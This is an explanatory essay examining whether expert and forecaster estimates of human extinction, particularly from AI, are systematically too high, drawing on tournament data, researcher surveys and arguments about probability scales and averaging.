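# Are expert probabilities of human extinction systematically too high?

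## What does it mean to say that extinction probabilities are too high?

An extinction probability is an estimate of how likely all humans are to die, usually from a named cause within a named period, such as an asteroid impact in the next hundred years or AI before 2100. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. Scientists can approximate the probability for asteroids from impact records and physics. For most other hazards, the number is a judgement by a researcher or forecaster, who may have spent anywhere from two minutes to several years thinking about it. Funders and governments weigh these judgements when they decide which dangers deserve money and laws. Critics suspect that many of the judgements are far too high, perhaps by a factor of thousands or more.

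Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, gave a typical estimate in a CBS interview in April 2025. He said the chance that AI systems become much smarter than people and take control is "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and that nearly every expert would accept that much. His own figure was 10 to 20 percent, which he called a "wild guess" (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). Hinton was talking about takeover, but an AI system could take control and leave people alive, so the chance of extinction from a takeover is at most the chance of a takeover, and may be much lower.

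The critic objects that the lower end of Hinton's range is a strong claim, although the range sounds like the least that anyone could commit to. Hardly anyone disputes that the chance is below 99 percent. But "more than 1 percent" rules out one in a thousand, one in a million and everything smaller, even though the event has never happened and nobody can describe in detail how it would. If the right figure is one in a million, the 1 percent floor is ten thousand times too high. Nobody can apply such a floor to every poorly understood hazard either, because giving a hundred independent hazards 1 percent each would put humanity's chance of surviving them all at about 37 percent.

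In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction from AI rest on neither past cases nor a dependable theory, and that a forecaster's track record could not reveal even a huge overestimate of the probability of rare events. They do not claim to know that the forecasts are too high, only that they "may be vast overestimates" and that nobody can be sure.

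### Credences, base rates and calibration

A credence is a person's degree of belief that something will happen, stated as a probability. The traditional way to pin it down, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, uses bets. If 10 pence is the price at which you would as soon buy as sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, your credence in rain is 10 percent. Extinction is an awkward thing to bet on, since no winner could collect. (A man in Britain tried something like it during the solar eclipse of August 1999, with a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended.)

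Odds express the same belief as the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A credence of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, and a credence of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99. Odds are easy to update on new evidence, because you multiply them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. If someone at 1 to 99 learns a fact that is ten times as likely if the event will happen, their odds become 10 to 99, a credence of about 9 percent.

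A base rate is how often an event has occurred among a set of past cases, called the reference class. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) recounts that in 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to find that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Those children were the reference class, and the base rate was roughly 36 percent. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgement. A car insurer can compare a customer with all drivers in the same city, or only with those of the same age who drive the same kind of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that the answers might differ by 20 percent or so, which an insurer can tolerate. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think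 that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 17 percent to several hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about 17 percent of them occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so no single forecast can have it. A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30 percent" every morning will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

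### Three meanings of "too high"

People who call an extinction estimate too high may mean different things, which are easier to tell apart in a medical example. Suppose a doctor feels a lump in a patient's neck and puts the chance of cancer at 10 percent.

One complaint is that a probability exceeds the long-run frequency of comparable cases. If hospital records show that 20 in every 1,000 such lumps are malignant, the doctor's figure is five times that frequency. This complaint requires a count and agreement on which cases are comparable. Among the hazards that could threaten everyone, asteroids come closest to meeting that standard. Researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate roughly how big an impact would darken the skies and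 ruin agriculture worldwide. Human extinction itself has not happened in the one history we can observe, and a single trial is a poor guide to a frequency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a coin tossed exactly once comes up heads either 0 or 100 percent of the time, whatever its bias.

An estimate can also be called too high because a better informed person would give a lower one. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10 percent, and a pathologist then examines a biopsy, finds nothing, and puts it near zero. By this standard the doctor's estimate was too high, although the doctor may have made no mistake. Philosophers call a probability an "expert probability" if you would adopt it as your own on learning what it was, much as most people adopt the weather forecaster's figure for rain. The relevant evidence is how estimates change as knowledge improves,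 but it is easy to misread. Someone with complete information would give every event either 0 or 100 percent, so in hindsight any estimate for a disaster that never came looks inflated. Falling estimates do not show a bias by themselves either. If 10 percent was exactly right for each of ten patients, biopsies will typically move about nine of the estimates to nearly zero and one to nearly 100 percent, leaving the average unchanged. To show that early estimates of hazards are systematically too high in this sense, a critic has to collect the estimates that rose as well as those that fell, and show that the average came down.

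The last complaint is that the doctor's evidence never supported 10 percent. The doctor took no account of the table of past cases in the drawer or of the patient's throat infection, which would explain the lump. To make this complaint, a critic has to argue about what the doctor knew and how strongly each piece of it bore on the question. Philosophers have tried to turn such arguments into a calculation. Rudolf Carnap devised formulas for the degree to which a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, but infinitely many formulas of that kind allow a person to learn from experience, and his reasons for preferring one of them convinced few critics. Ramsey doubted that such relations of support exist, and said that he could not perceive them. So the evidence probably allows a range of reasonable probabilities, and an estimate is "too high" in this sense if it is above that range. This is still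 the most promising meaning for a critic of extinction estimates, because it does not require a record of past extinctions or knowledge that nobody has yet.

None of these complaints follows from the mere fact that a catastrophe didn't happen. If one forecaster gives extinction a 10 percent chance and another gives it one in a million, survival has a probability of 0.9 on the first view and 0.999999 on the second. Survival therefore shifts the odds on which of them is right by a factor of only 1.11 in the second forecaster's favour. Extinction would shift those odds by a factor of 100,000 in the first forecaster's favour, but nobody would be alive to observe it.

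### Can a one-off probability be wrong at all?

A more radical objection is that the whole question is confused. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that "P(doom)", slang for a person's credence that AI will wipe out humanity, describes the speaker's state of mind. The subjective theory of probability requires only that a person's credences be consistent with one another. If someone says 30 percent, the number can't be shown to be wrong whether AI goes well or badly. A superforecaster who gives a ceasefire a 17 percent chance has made hundreds of other forecasts on similar questions, and others can check how accurate they were. There is no such set of questions for extinction. Graunt's figure could also be checked, since the parish registers would have shown the error if he had doubled it. But if an AI researcher moves from 5 percent to 7.5 percent after imagining a different route to disaster,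 no record can show whether the change was a mistake.

The objection is right about outcomes, and it extends the point about single non-occurrences. But most critics of extinction estimates should be reluctant to accept it in full, because a number that cannot be wrong cannot be too high either. Anyone who does accept it in full can say only that a 1 percent estimate is meaningless, not that it is an overestimate.

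The objection also depends on a very permissive version of the subjective theory, in which credences only have to be consistent with one another. Under that version, a person could be 99.9 percent sure of any absurd claim without error, as long as their other credences fitted. Many philosophers who treat probability as degree of belief require more. Ramsey thought that the best credence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome was, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), a philosophy article, similarly argues that calling a probability about an individual case a credence does not solve the problem, because one still has to work out which objective considerations should constrain it.

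At least some considerations bear on the probability of extinction. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), lists the obvious ones for AI. Most technologies do not destroy the world, and the world has lasted for eons, so the starting estimate should be low. But AI is more likely to destroy the world than most technologies are, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an average one. These considerations do not determine a particular number (Alexander's own, in the essay, is 20 percent by 2100), but they make some numbers better supported than others.

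Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, gave a more practical reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman points out that people who distrust the numbers still make claims about likelihood in words, which readers interpret in widely different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible". Hickman also shows how useful a number can be for an event that happens once. In the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Foreign Policy published an article calling an attack unlikely, President Biden called one a "distinct possibility", and Al Jazeera published a piece that ruled it out. A reader could hardly combine those remarks into one answer. Over the same weeks, the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent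 on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion. This is one case, picked after the fact, but it is evidence against the idea that probabilities for single events are useless in general. It is weaker evidence against the worry about extinction, because wars have plenty of precedents.

Hickman's best argument concerns how people revise their estimates, and it works partly because of a mistake in its example. A sceptic puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million, and a worrier puts it at 10 percent. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, moves to one in a thousand; the worrier, who had given it 80 percent, moves to 10.2 percent. The sceptic's figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the original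 estimate, which is ten times the stated one in a million. So even requiring only consistency rules out some sets of estimates. Anyone who gives an extinction estimate is also committed to other estimates, some of them about events that people will live to see, and those can prove wrong.

The forum post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives about the same figure on the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike is canonical because observations of orbits bear directly on it and would lead people to the same estimate wherever they started. The chance of extinction from AI is not canonical, because another year without disaster fits optimistic and pessimistic frameworks about equally well, and the same news can push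 them apart. For example, if an AI system finds many security flaws, one observer concludes that capability is outrunning control, while another expects the warning to finally make regulators act. The evidence then narrows the probability to a range, and a person's estimate within that range reflects the framework they started from.

This seems right about the current evidence, but the post overreaches when it claims that a thousand years of safe AI would not change people's starting opinions. That is true only of pessimists who don't say when they expect extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent a year, for example, would have given humanity about a two-in-a-billion chance of surviving that long.

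## What probabilities have experts and forecasters given?

The most elaborate attempt to collect extinction probabilities was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 169 people. Eighty were experts, who mostly specialized in AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats, though a smaller group studied dangers to humanity in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of forecasting events up to about two years ahead.

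Participants received background material on each hazard, including any earlier expert estimates. They wrote forecasts with their reasons, then argued about them in teams. The institute could not score forecasts about 2100 soon enough to reward accuracy, so it paid bonuses for writing reasons that persuaded others and for accurately predicting what others would forecast. Participants also answered dozens of shorter-range questions that the institute could later score.

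The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The format may partly explain this. In a comment under the announcement, one participant recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive. By then, the participant had forgotten most of the reasoning behind the forecast.

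The median expert gave human extinction from any cause by 2100 a 6 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1 percent. Both groups thought a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity was much more likely, with medians of 20 and 9 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. For extinction caused by nuclear war, it was 0.55 percent among the nuclear experts and 0.074 percent among the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median for engineered pathogens was lower still, at 0.01 percent.

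The gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates was much larger for AI than for nuclear war in percentage points, but about the same as a ratio. The experts' figure was roughly eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear war.

The answers also depend heavily on the deadline. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.02 percent, 200 times the superforecasters' median of one in a million. All these answers predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the month after the tournament ended.

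### The spread inside each group

Participants in the XPT disagreed very widely, which the medians don't show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) analyzes their individual answers, pooling experts with superforecasters. It reports annual risks, which the table converts to risks for the whole period from 2023 to 2100. The percentiles and medians exclude answers of exactly zero.

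| Cause of extinction | Answers | Exact zeros | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 157 | 5 | 0.001% | 2.2% | 49% |
| AI | 163 | 7 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 37% |
| Nuclear war | 161 | 10 | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 159 | 9 | 0.00002% | 0.005% | 1% |

For AI, estimates near the top of the range were several hundred thousand times as high as those near the bottom, even after Grilo excluded the most extreme tenth of the answers. With those included, the lowest answer above zero was about one in 100 billion and the highest about 92 percent. The superforecasters' estimates alone varied about as much, with the highest about 100 billion times the lowest.

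The AI experts' estimates varied less. Of the 29 who answered, two gave figures orders of magnitude below everyone else's, and the rest were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. The estimates from the 15 people who study risks to humanity in general differed by only one or two orders of magnitude. Estimates for nearer dates varied much more. The AI experts' probabilities of extinction from AI by 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude.

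Seven people gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, and six of them were superforecasters. This is odd, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero, and superforecasters in particular should know that. Grilo supposes that they meant "astronomically low" and rounded. That seems likely, but readers then can't tell whether the forecasters had one in a million in mind or one in a trillion.

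### Three averages of the same answers

When answers differ this much, the choice of average can affect the headline figure more than the choice of forecasters. Suppose three people put a risk at one in a million, 1 percent and 50 percent. The mean is 17 percent, the median is 1 percent, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three probabilities multiplied together) is about 0.17 percent. If the most sceptical person switches to one in a billion, the mean is still 17 percent and the median 1 percent, but the geometric mean falls by a factor of ten.

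Grilo's figures for AI show the same thing in the real data. The mean annual risk is 0.120 percent, the median is 0.0129 percent and the geometric mean is 0.00548 percent. If these rates held for all 78 years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2100 would be about 9 percent, 1 percent and 0.4 percent, respectively. Dropping the zeros matters here too, because a single zero would have made the geometric mean zero. A journalist could accurately report any of the three as the "average forecast" for extinction, so the term means little unless the type of average is specified. Which average a decision-maker should use is a separate question.

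### Surveys of AI researchers

The figures that appear most often in the press come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. Some of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This covers more than extinction, and the general version of the question has no deadline.

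The 1,321 researchers who answered the general version of the question gave probabilities from 0 to 100 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers between 0 and 70 percent. AI Impacts also tried other wordings, including one limited to the next hundred years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5 percent on three of the four variants and 10 percent on the fourth. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

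AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for the general question. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of that question, covering 1,489 respondents, 51 percent put the probability at 10 percent or higher, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or higher. About one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied.

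The researchers' median answer doubled in fourteen months, but a small shift in opinion could have caused all of that increase. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when the share of respondents who say 10 percent or more rises from 49 to 51 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also continued to collect forecasts through a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. For 2030, the figures were 0.08 and 1 percent. An expert whose forecasts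 are consistent can't think extinction more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, so the same experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 can't be above 2 percent in the slow case or 10 percent in the rapid one.

People who work on these dangers for a living give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in the field, gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Like AI Impacts' question, theirs covers more than extinction, but it has a deadline and isn't limited to AI.

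Published estimates also feed back into new ones. Kauk asked 241 large language models AI Impacts' general question and found a median of 10 percent, with 90 percent of the models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. But nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that 10 percent is right.

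### What individuals said in 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Colleagues and other researchers then gave their own estimates in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several of them, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) added two from the extremes. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarised others in Czech, from filmed interviews with current and former employees of AI companies.

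| Person | Event | Deadline | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Next ten years | Over 10% | Axios |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | None given | At least 10% | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None given | About 50% | SMARTmania |
| Elon Musk | AI catastrophe, not defined | None given | Up to 20% | Axios |
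| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (in 2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | None given | 99.99% | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "Doom" | None given | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |

Only Hubinger's entry has both a clear event and a deadline, but the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports the deadline inconsistently. The body of the article quotes him as giving more than 10 percent "within the next decade", while the summary at the top of the page has "this decade", which would leave only about four years.

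Axios reports Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as a chance of extinction, although he gave it for an AI takeover. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he has since told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable".

Reports of a forecast can easily omit its conditions as well as its deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent, but *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he was assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate could be far lower if he expects governments or companies to act.

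Lists like this one also lean towards high figures, because people who think the danger is negligible seldom put a number on it. The philosopher David Thorstad is an exception. In 2021 he reluctantly put the chance of doom from AI by 2070 at one in five million. At least a tenth of the superforecasters in the XPT gave even lower figures, even though they were forecasting to a later date, but some forum readers found Thorstad's estimate incredible.

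### Do nearly all experts fall between 1 and 99 percent?

The upper limit in Hinton's claim about nearly every expert is reasonably well supported. The highest answer on AI in the XPT was about 92 percent. Some researchers in the 2023 survey answered 100 percent, but at least 95 percent of respondents answered 70 percent or less.

The lower limit fits the forecasts much less well when the question is extinction by 2100. About half of the XPT's participants, including those who answered zero, put extinction from AI at 1 percent or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, so more than half of them were below 1 percent. The AI experts come closer to Hinton's description, because at least half of them gave 3 percent or more. But many of the rest gave between 0.1 and 1 percent, so "nearly every" is an exaggeration even for the AI experts.

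AI Impacts' question is closer to what Hinton was talking about, since it includes permanent disempowerment and has no deadline. At least half of the researchers who answered it in 2023 gave 5 percent or more, and at least one in twenty gave zero. The share of researchers who gave between 1 and 99 percent must therefore be between about 50 and 95 percent. It would be fair to say "nearly every expert" only if the share were near the top of that range, and even then only about AI researchers and a loss of control at any time in the future.

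## Does a range from 1 to 99 percent leave out most of the possibilities?

Hinton's range of 1 to 99 percent covers 98 of the 100 points on the percentage scale, but it looks much narrower on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal space to equal ratios. On that scale, the step from one in a million to one in 100,000 is as long as the step from 1 to 10 percent. Ten such steps, or orders of magnitude, separate one in 10 billion from certainty. Hinton's range covers just under two of them, and the other eight are below 1 percent.

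The XPT's nonzero answers on extinction from AI spanned more than ten orders of magnitude. A critic can therefore say that a floor of 1 percent excludes most of the possibilities before anyone has looked at the evidence.

### Percentages and basis points

The forum user AGB suspected that people give higher probabilities for unlikely events because they think in percentages. People in finance often work in basis points, which are hundredths of a percent. If everyone used them for probabilities, AGB suggested, the usual figure for something very unlikely might be 1 basis point, or one in 10,000, instead of 1 percent. Counting in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) would make it a hundred times smaller again. AGB objected that answers shouldn't depend on the unit, and surveys can test whether they do.

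AGB disputed the claim that nobody could be more than 99 percent confident that humanity will die out within a billion years. This was not a claim about extinction this century. AGB thought such confidence was easy to reach. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 10,000 years, then 50 percent for the 20,000 after that, 50 percent for the next 40,000, and so on. To reach a billion years, humanity would have to survive between 16 and 17 of these periods in a row, which has a probability of about 0.001 percent.

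Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that percentages had nothing to do with it. He thought people should be "very hesitant to assign 99%+ probabilities without a good argument", and that the argument has to be better the closer they get to certainty. He didn't think AGB's coin tosses were a good enough argument. Human extinction next year also requires many events, because Alice has to die, and Bob, and everyone else. Nobody estimates its probability by multiplying the probabilities of each death, because one catastrophe could cause them all. Similarly, one very stable form of civilisation could carry humanity through all of AGB's periods. Christiano compared the problem to asking, before anyone had built a reliable computer, whether a machine could carry out trillions of operations without an error that ruined the result. Someone who multiplied the error rates of the day would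 have been very confident that it couldn't.

AGB wasn't satisfied, and argued that if people counted in millionths, Christiano would presumably have written that they should hesitate to go above 999,999 millionths, because a million "is getting to be a big number". AGB asked what calculation had led him to 99 percent in particular.

Both of them have a point. As Christiano said, changing the unit doesn't change how much evidence a claim needs. But the evidence needed grows smoothly as the odds get longer, with no jump at 99 percent, so a person can give a probability as extreme as their evidence supports. Going from odds of 99 to 1 to odds of 9,999 to 1 takes evidence about a hundred times as strong, and going from there to 999,999 to 1 takes another hundredfold increase.

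Another participant gave a reason for 99 percent that doesn't depend on the unit. The participant guessed that when a fairly good forecaster studies an unfamiliar question and becomes completely confident, the forecaster is wrong between 0.1 and 5 percent of the time. The participant's own rate was a little under 1 percent, including slips such as overlooking the word "not" in a question. This is a good reason to doubt one's own certainty, but it doesn't support a floor of 1 percent under every probability, because an average error rate covers both shaky claims and nearly certain ones. The same participant put the risk of nuclear war or climate change directly causing human extinction this century below 0.1 percent.

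Nobody can keep all their probabilities moderate. A billion years is a million millennia, as AGB pointed out. If the chance of getting through each millennium, given survival up to then, is at most 99.99 percent, the chance of getting through all of them is less than one in 10^43. So anyone who gives survival for a billion years a reasonable chance has to be extremely confident of surviving most individual millennia.

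AGB considered survival nearly impossible, so Christiano's caution set a 1 percent minimum on humanity's chances of surviving. Applied to the risk from a new technology this century, the same rule sets a minimum on the probability of extinction. Because the rule can make people more optimistic or more pessimistic depending on the question, it can't show whether their extinction estimates are too high.

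### The choice of scale

The logarithmic scale has a similar problem. It gives eight orders of magnitude to probabilities of extinction below 1 percent, but fits everything from 10 percent to certainty into one. A 99.9999 percent chance of extinction appears very close to a 90 percent chance, although it makes humanity's chance of survival 100,000 times smaller.

The log-odds scale is symmetric around 50 percent. Probabilities of 1 percent and 99 percent are equally far from the middle, as are one in a million and 999,999 in a million. The range from 1 to 99 percent still looks narrow on this scale, but it leaves out as much at the top as at the bottom.

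The table shows what happens when someone who claims to know nothing spreads their belief evenly over each of four scales. The last three stop at one in 10 billion because a logarithmic scale has no natural end.

| Scale on which belief is even | Belief below 1% | Belief from 1 to 99% | Belief above 99% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 1% | 98% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
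| Log-odds of extinction | 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Logarithm of the probability of extinction | 80% | 20% | 0.04% | 0.001% | 4.3% |
| Logarithm of the probability of survival | 0.04% | 20% | 80% | 99.999% | 95.7% |

The last two rows differ only in which outcome's probability we take the logarithm of. One makes extinction very unlikely and the other makes it almost certain. Nobody would accept the last row, but that is because people already believe extinction is the less likely outcome, not because of anything about scales. The same belief makes it seem natural to take the logarithm of extinction's probability. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues more generally that when the data hardly constrain a probability, the language someone chooses to describe the possibilities is "just an arbitrary coordinate selected in the void".

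So the critic needs a base rate or other evidence that extinction is unlikely. Alexander's remark about most technologies not destroying the world suggests that there is some. The scale can't provide this evidence, but it helps show what a 1 percent estimate requires. If the evidence apart from a particular argument about AI puts extinction at one in a million, the argument has to be strong enough to multiply the odds by about 10,000 before 1 percent is reasonable. Evidence that strong would also raise an estimate of 1 percent to about 99 percent, though on a percentage scale the rise from one in a million to 1 percent looks tiny.

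### The median and the mean of an unknown probability

Suppose the critic has good reasons to think extinction is unlikely, and the third row of the table fairly describes someone's uncertainty. The median is one in 100,000, so that person thinks the true figure is as likely to be below that as above it. But the mean is 4.3 percent, which is well inside Hinton's range.

The "true figure" here is the probability that a much better informed person would give, such as someone who knew how hard it is to control an advanced AI system but not how events would turn out. titotal (2024), a pseudonymous forum writer, gives an example with only three possibilities in the draft post *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*. Harriet gives 5 percent to a view on which AI will almost certainly kill everyone, 70 percent to a view on which the chance is 1 percent, and 25 percent to a view on which it is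 one in a trillion. Her overall probability of extinction is 5 percent plus 0.7 percent plus almost nothing, or 5.7 percent. Her median estimate is 1 percent, and nearly all of the 5.7 percent comes from the first view, which she thinks is probably wrong.

An unlikely view can still count for a lot. If one of 100 identical bottles of wine contains a lethal poison and you drink one at random, your chance of dying is 1 percent, even though the median bottle is harmless and you will drink only once. If many people did the same, about one in 100 of them would die. Someone who sold bets on your death at the median price, which is nothing, would expect to lose money.

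The same rule gives the 4.3 percent. Each order of magnitude between one in 10 billion and 1 has a tenth of the belief. Within the highest one, from 10 to 100 percent, the average probability is about 39 percent, so a tenth of the belief contributes 3.9 percentage points to the mean. The one below it, from 1 to 10 percent, contributes a tenth as much, or 0.39 points, and the next contributes 0.039. All ten together come to 4.34 percent. In general, if someone spreads their belief evenly over the logarithms from a lower limit *a* to an upper limit *b*, then

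mean = (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *b* = 1 and *a* = one in 10 billion, this is 1 divided by 23.03. About 99 percent of the mean comes from the fifth of the belief that lies above 1 percent.

If the person becomes sure that the true figure is no higher than 1 percent, the upper limit falls to 0.01 and only eight orders of magnitude remain. The mean is then 0.01 divided by 18.42, or about 0.05 percent, which is 80 times lower. Adding smaller possibilities lowers the mean much less. Extending the range down to one in 10^20 makes the median 100,000 times smaller but only halves the mean, to 2.2 percent, and it does so only because it shifts belief away from the highest values. Lowering the mean to one in a million this way would require a range of more than 400,000 orders of magnitude.

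The logarithmic argument has a serious difficulty, because the mean depends almost entirely on how much belief remains above 1 percent, however many possibilities lie below it. Anyone whose overall probability is one in a million can give at most one chance in 10,000 to the true figure being 1 percent or more, since that alone would contribute one in a million to the mean. Thorstad's figure of one in five million allows at most one chance in 50,000. Those views may be reasonable, but they are very confident, and people who say "the true probability could easily be one in a million" usually mean something much weaker.

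The mean is the right number for a bet on whether one event happens, but it can mislead people about repeated risks. If the annual risk of some disaster is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent, the mean is 5 percent, which is the correct chance of disaster next year. A person who then applied 5 percent to each of the next hundred years would put the chance of avoiding the disaster at about 0.6 percent. The correct answer is about 50 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is zero every year.

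titotal thinks that using the mean leads to absurd results, and describes a cosmologist to show it. A journalist asks the cosmologist how likely it is that our world is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. He has no idea. When the journalist presses him, he gives a 1 percent chance to each of the hundred orders of magnitude from 10^-100 up to 1. When the article appears a few days later, the headline says that he predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown, although the median of his spread is 10^-50. titotal puts the chance of an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs at about one in a million this century. By that comparison, a danger for which nobody has any evidence is more than 4,000 times as likely as one that astronomers can study.

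In the story, the cosmologist then gets a device that would permanently remove the danger of shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. If he goes by the mean, he should use it, because it would replace a 1 in 230 risk with a smaller one. titotal would refuse, and most people probably would too.

The cosmologist's refusal is evidence about his beliefs rather than an objection to the mean. If a credence is what someone would bet at, and the two disasters would be equally bad, then a person who won't accept a one in a thousand risk to remove the danger of shutdown gives that danger a credence below one in a thousand. So the even spread never accurately described his beliefs. Will Howard made much the same point in a reply to titotal, where he thought that averaging the distribution was fine but that the cosmologist had started from the wrong one. One warning sign was that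 the mean depended so heavily on the lower limit, which the cosmologist had chosen arbitrarily.

Howard also noted that statisticians have a standard starting distribution for the chance of a yes-or-no event, the Jeffreys prior. It is symmetrical, so its mean is 50 percent, and it puts only about 6 percent of the belief below 1 percent. Those probabilities are plainly too high for the shutdown of a simulation. Howard's explanation is that most things that could be true are not, which should lower the probability a lot, while the existence of a specific argument for the simulation should raise it again somewhat. He didn't know how to turn such an argument into a number, and nobody knows how to do it for extinction either. Spreading belief evenly over the orders of magnitude doesn't avoid the problem, because it assigns a fifth, or a hundredth, of the belief to the most dangerous possibilities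 whether or not that share is justified.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist, is the most ambitious attempt to show that people have overestimated the danger from AI because they mishandle this kind of uncertainty. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation that had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15 percent if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The essay's best estimate was 1.6 percent, which covers any outcome in which an AI system escapes control and permanently disempowers humanity, including extinction.

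The essay adapts a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe happens only if every step in a chain happens. The author asked 42 readers of forums whose members are interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
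| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

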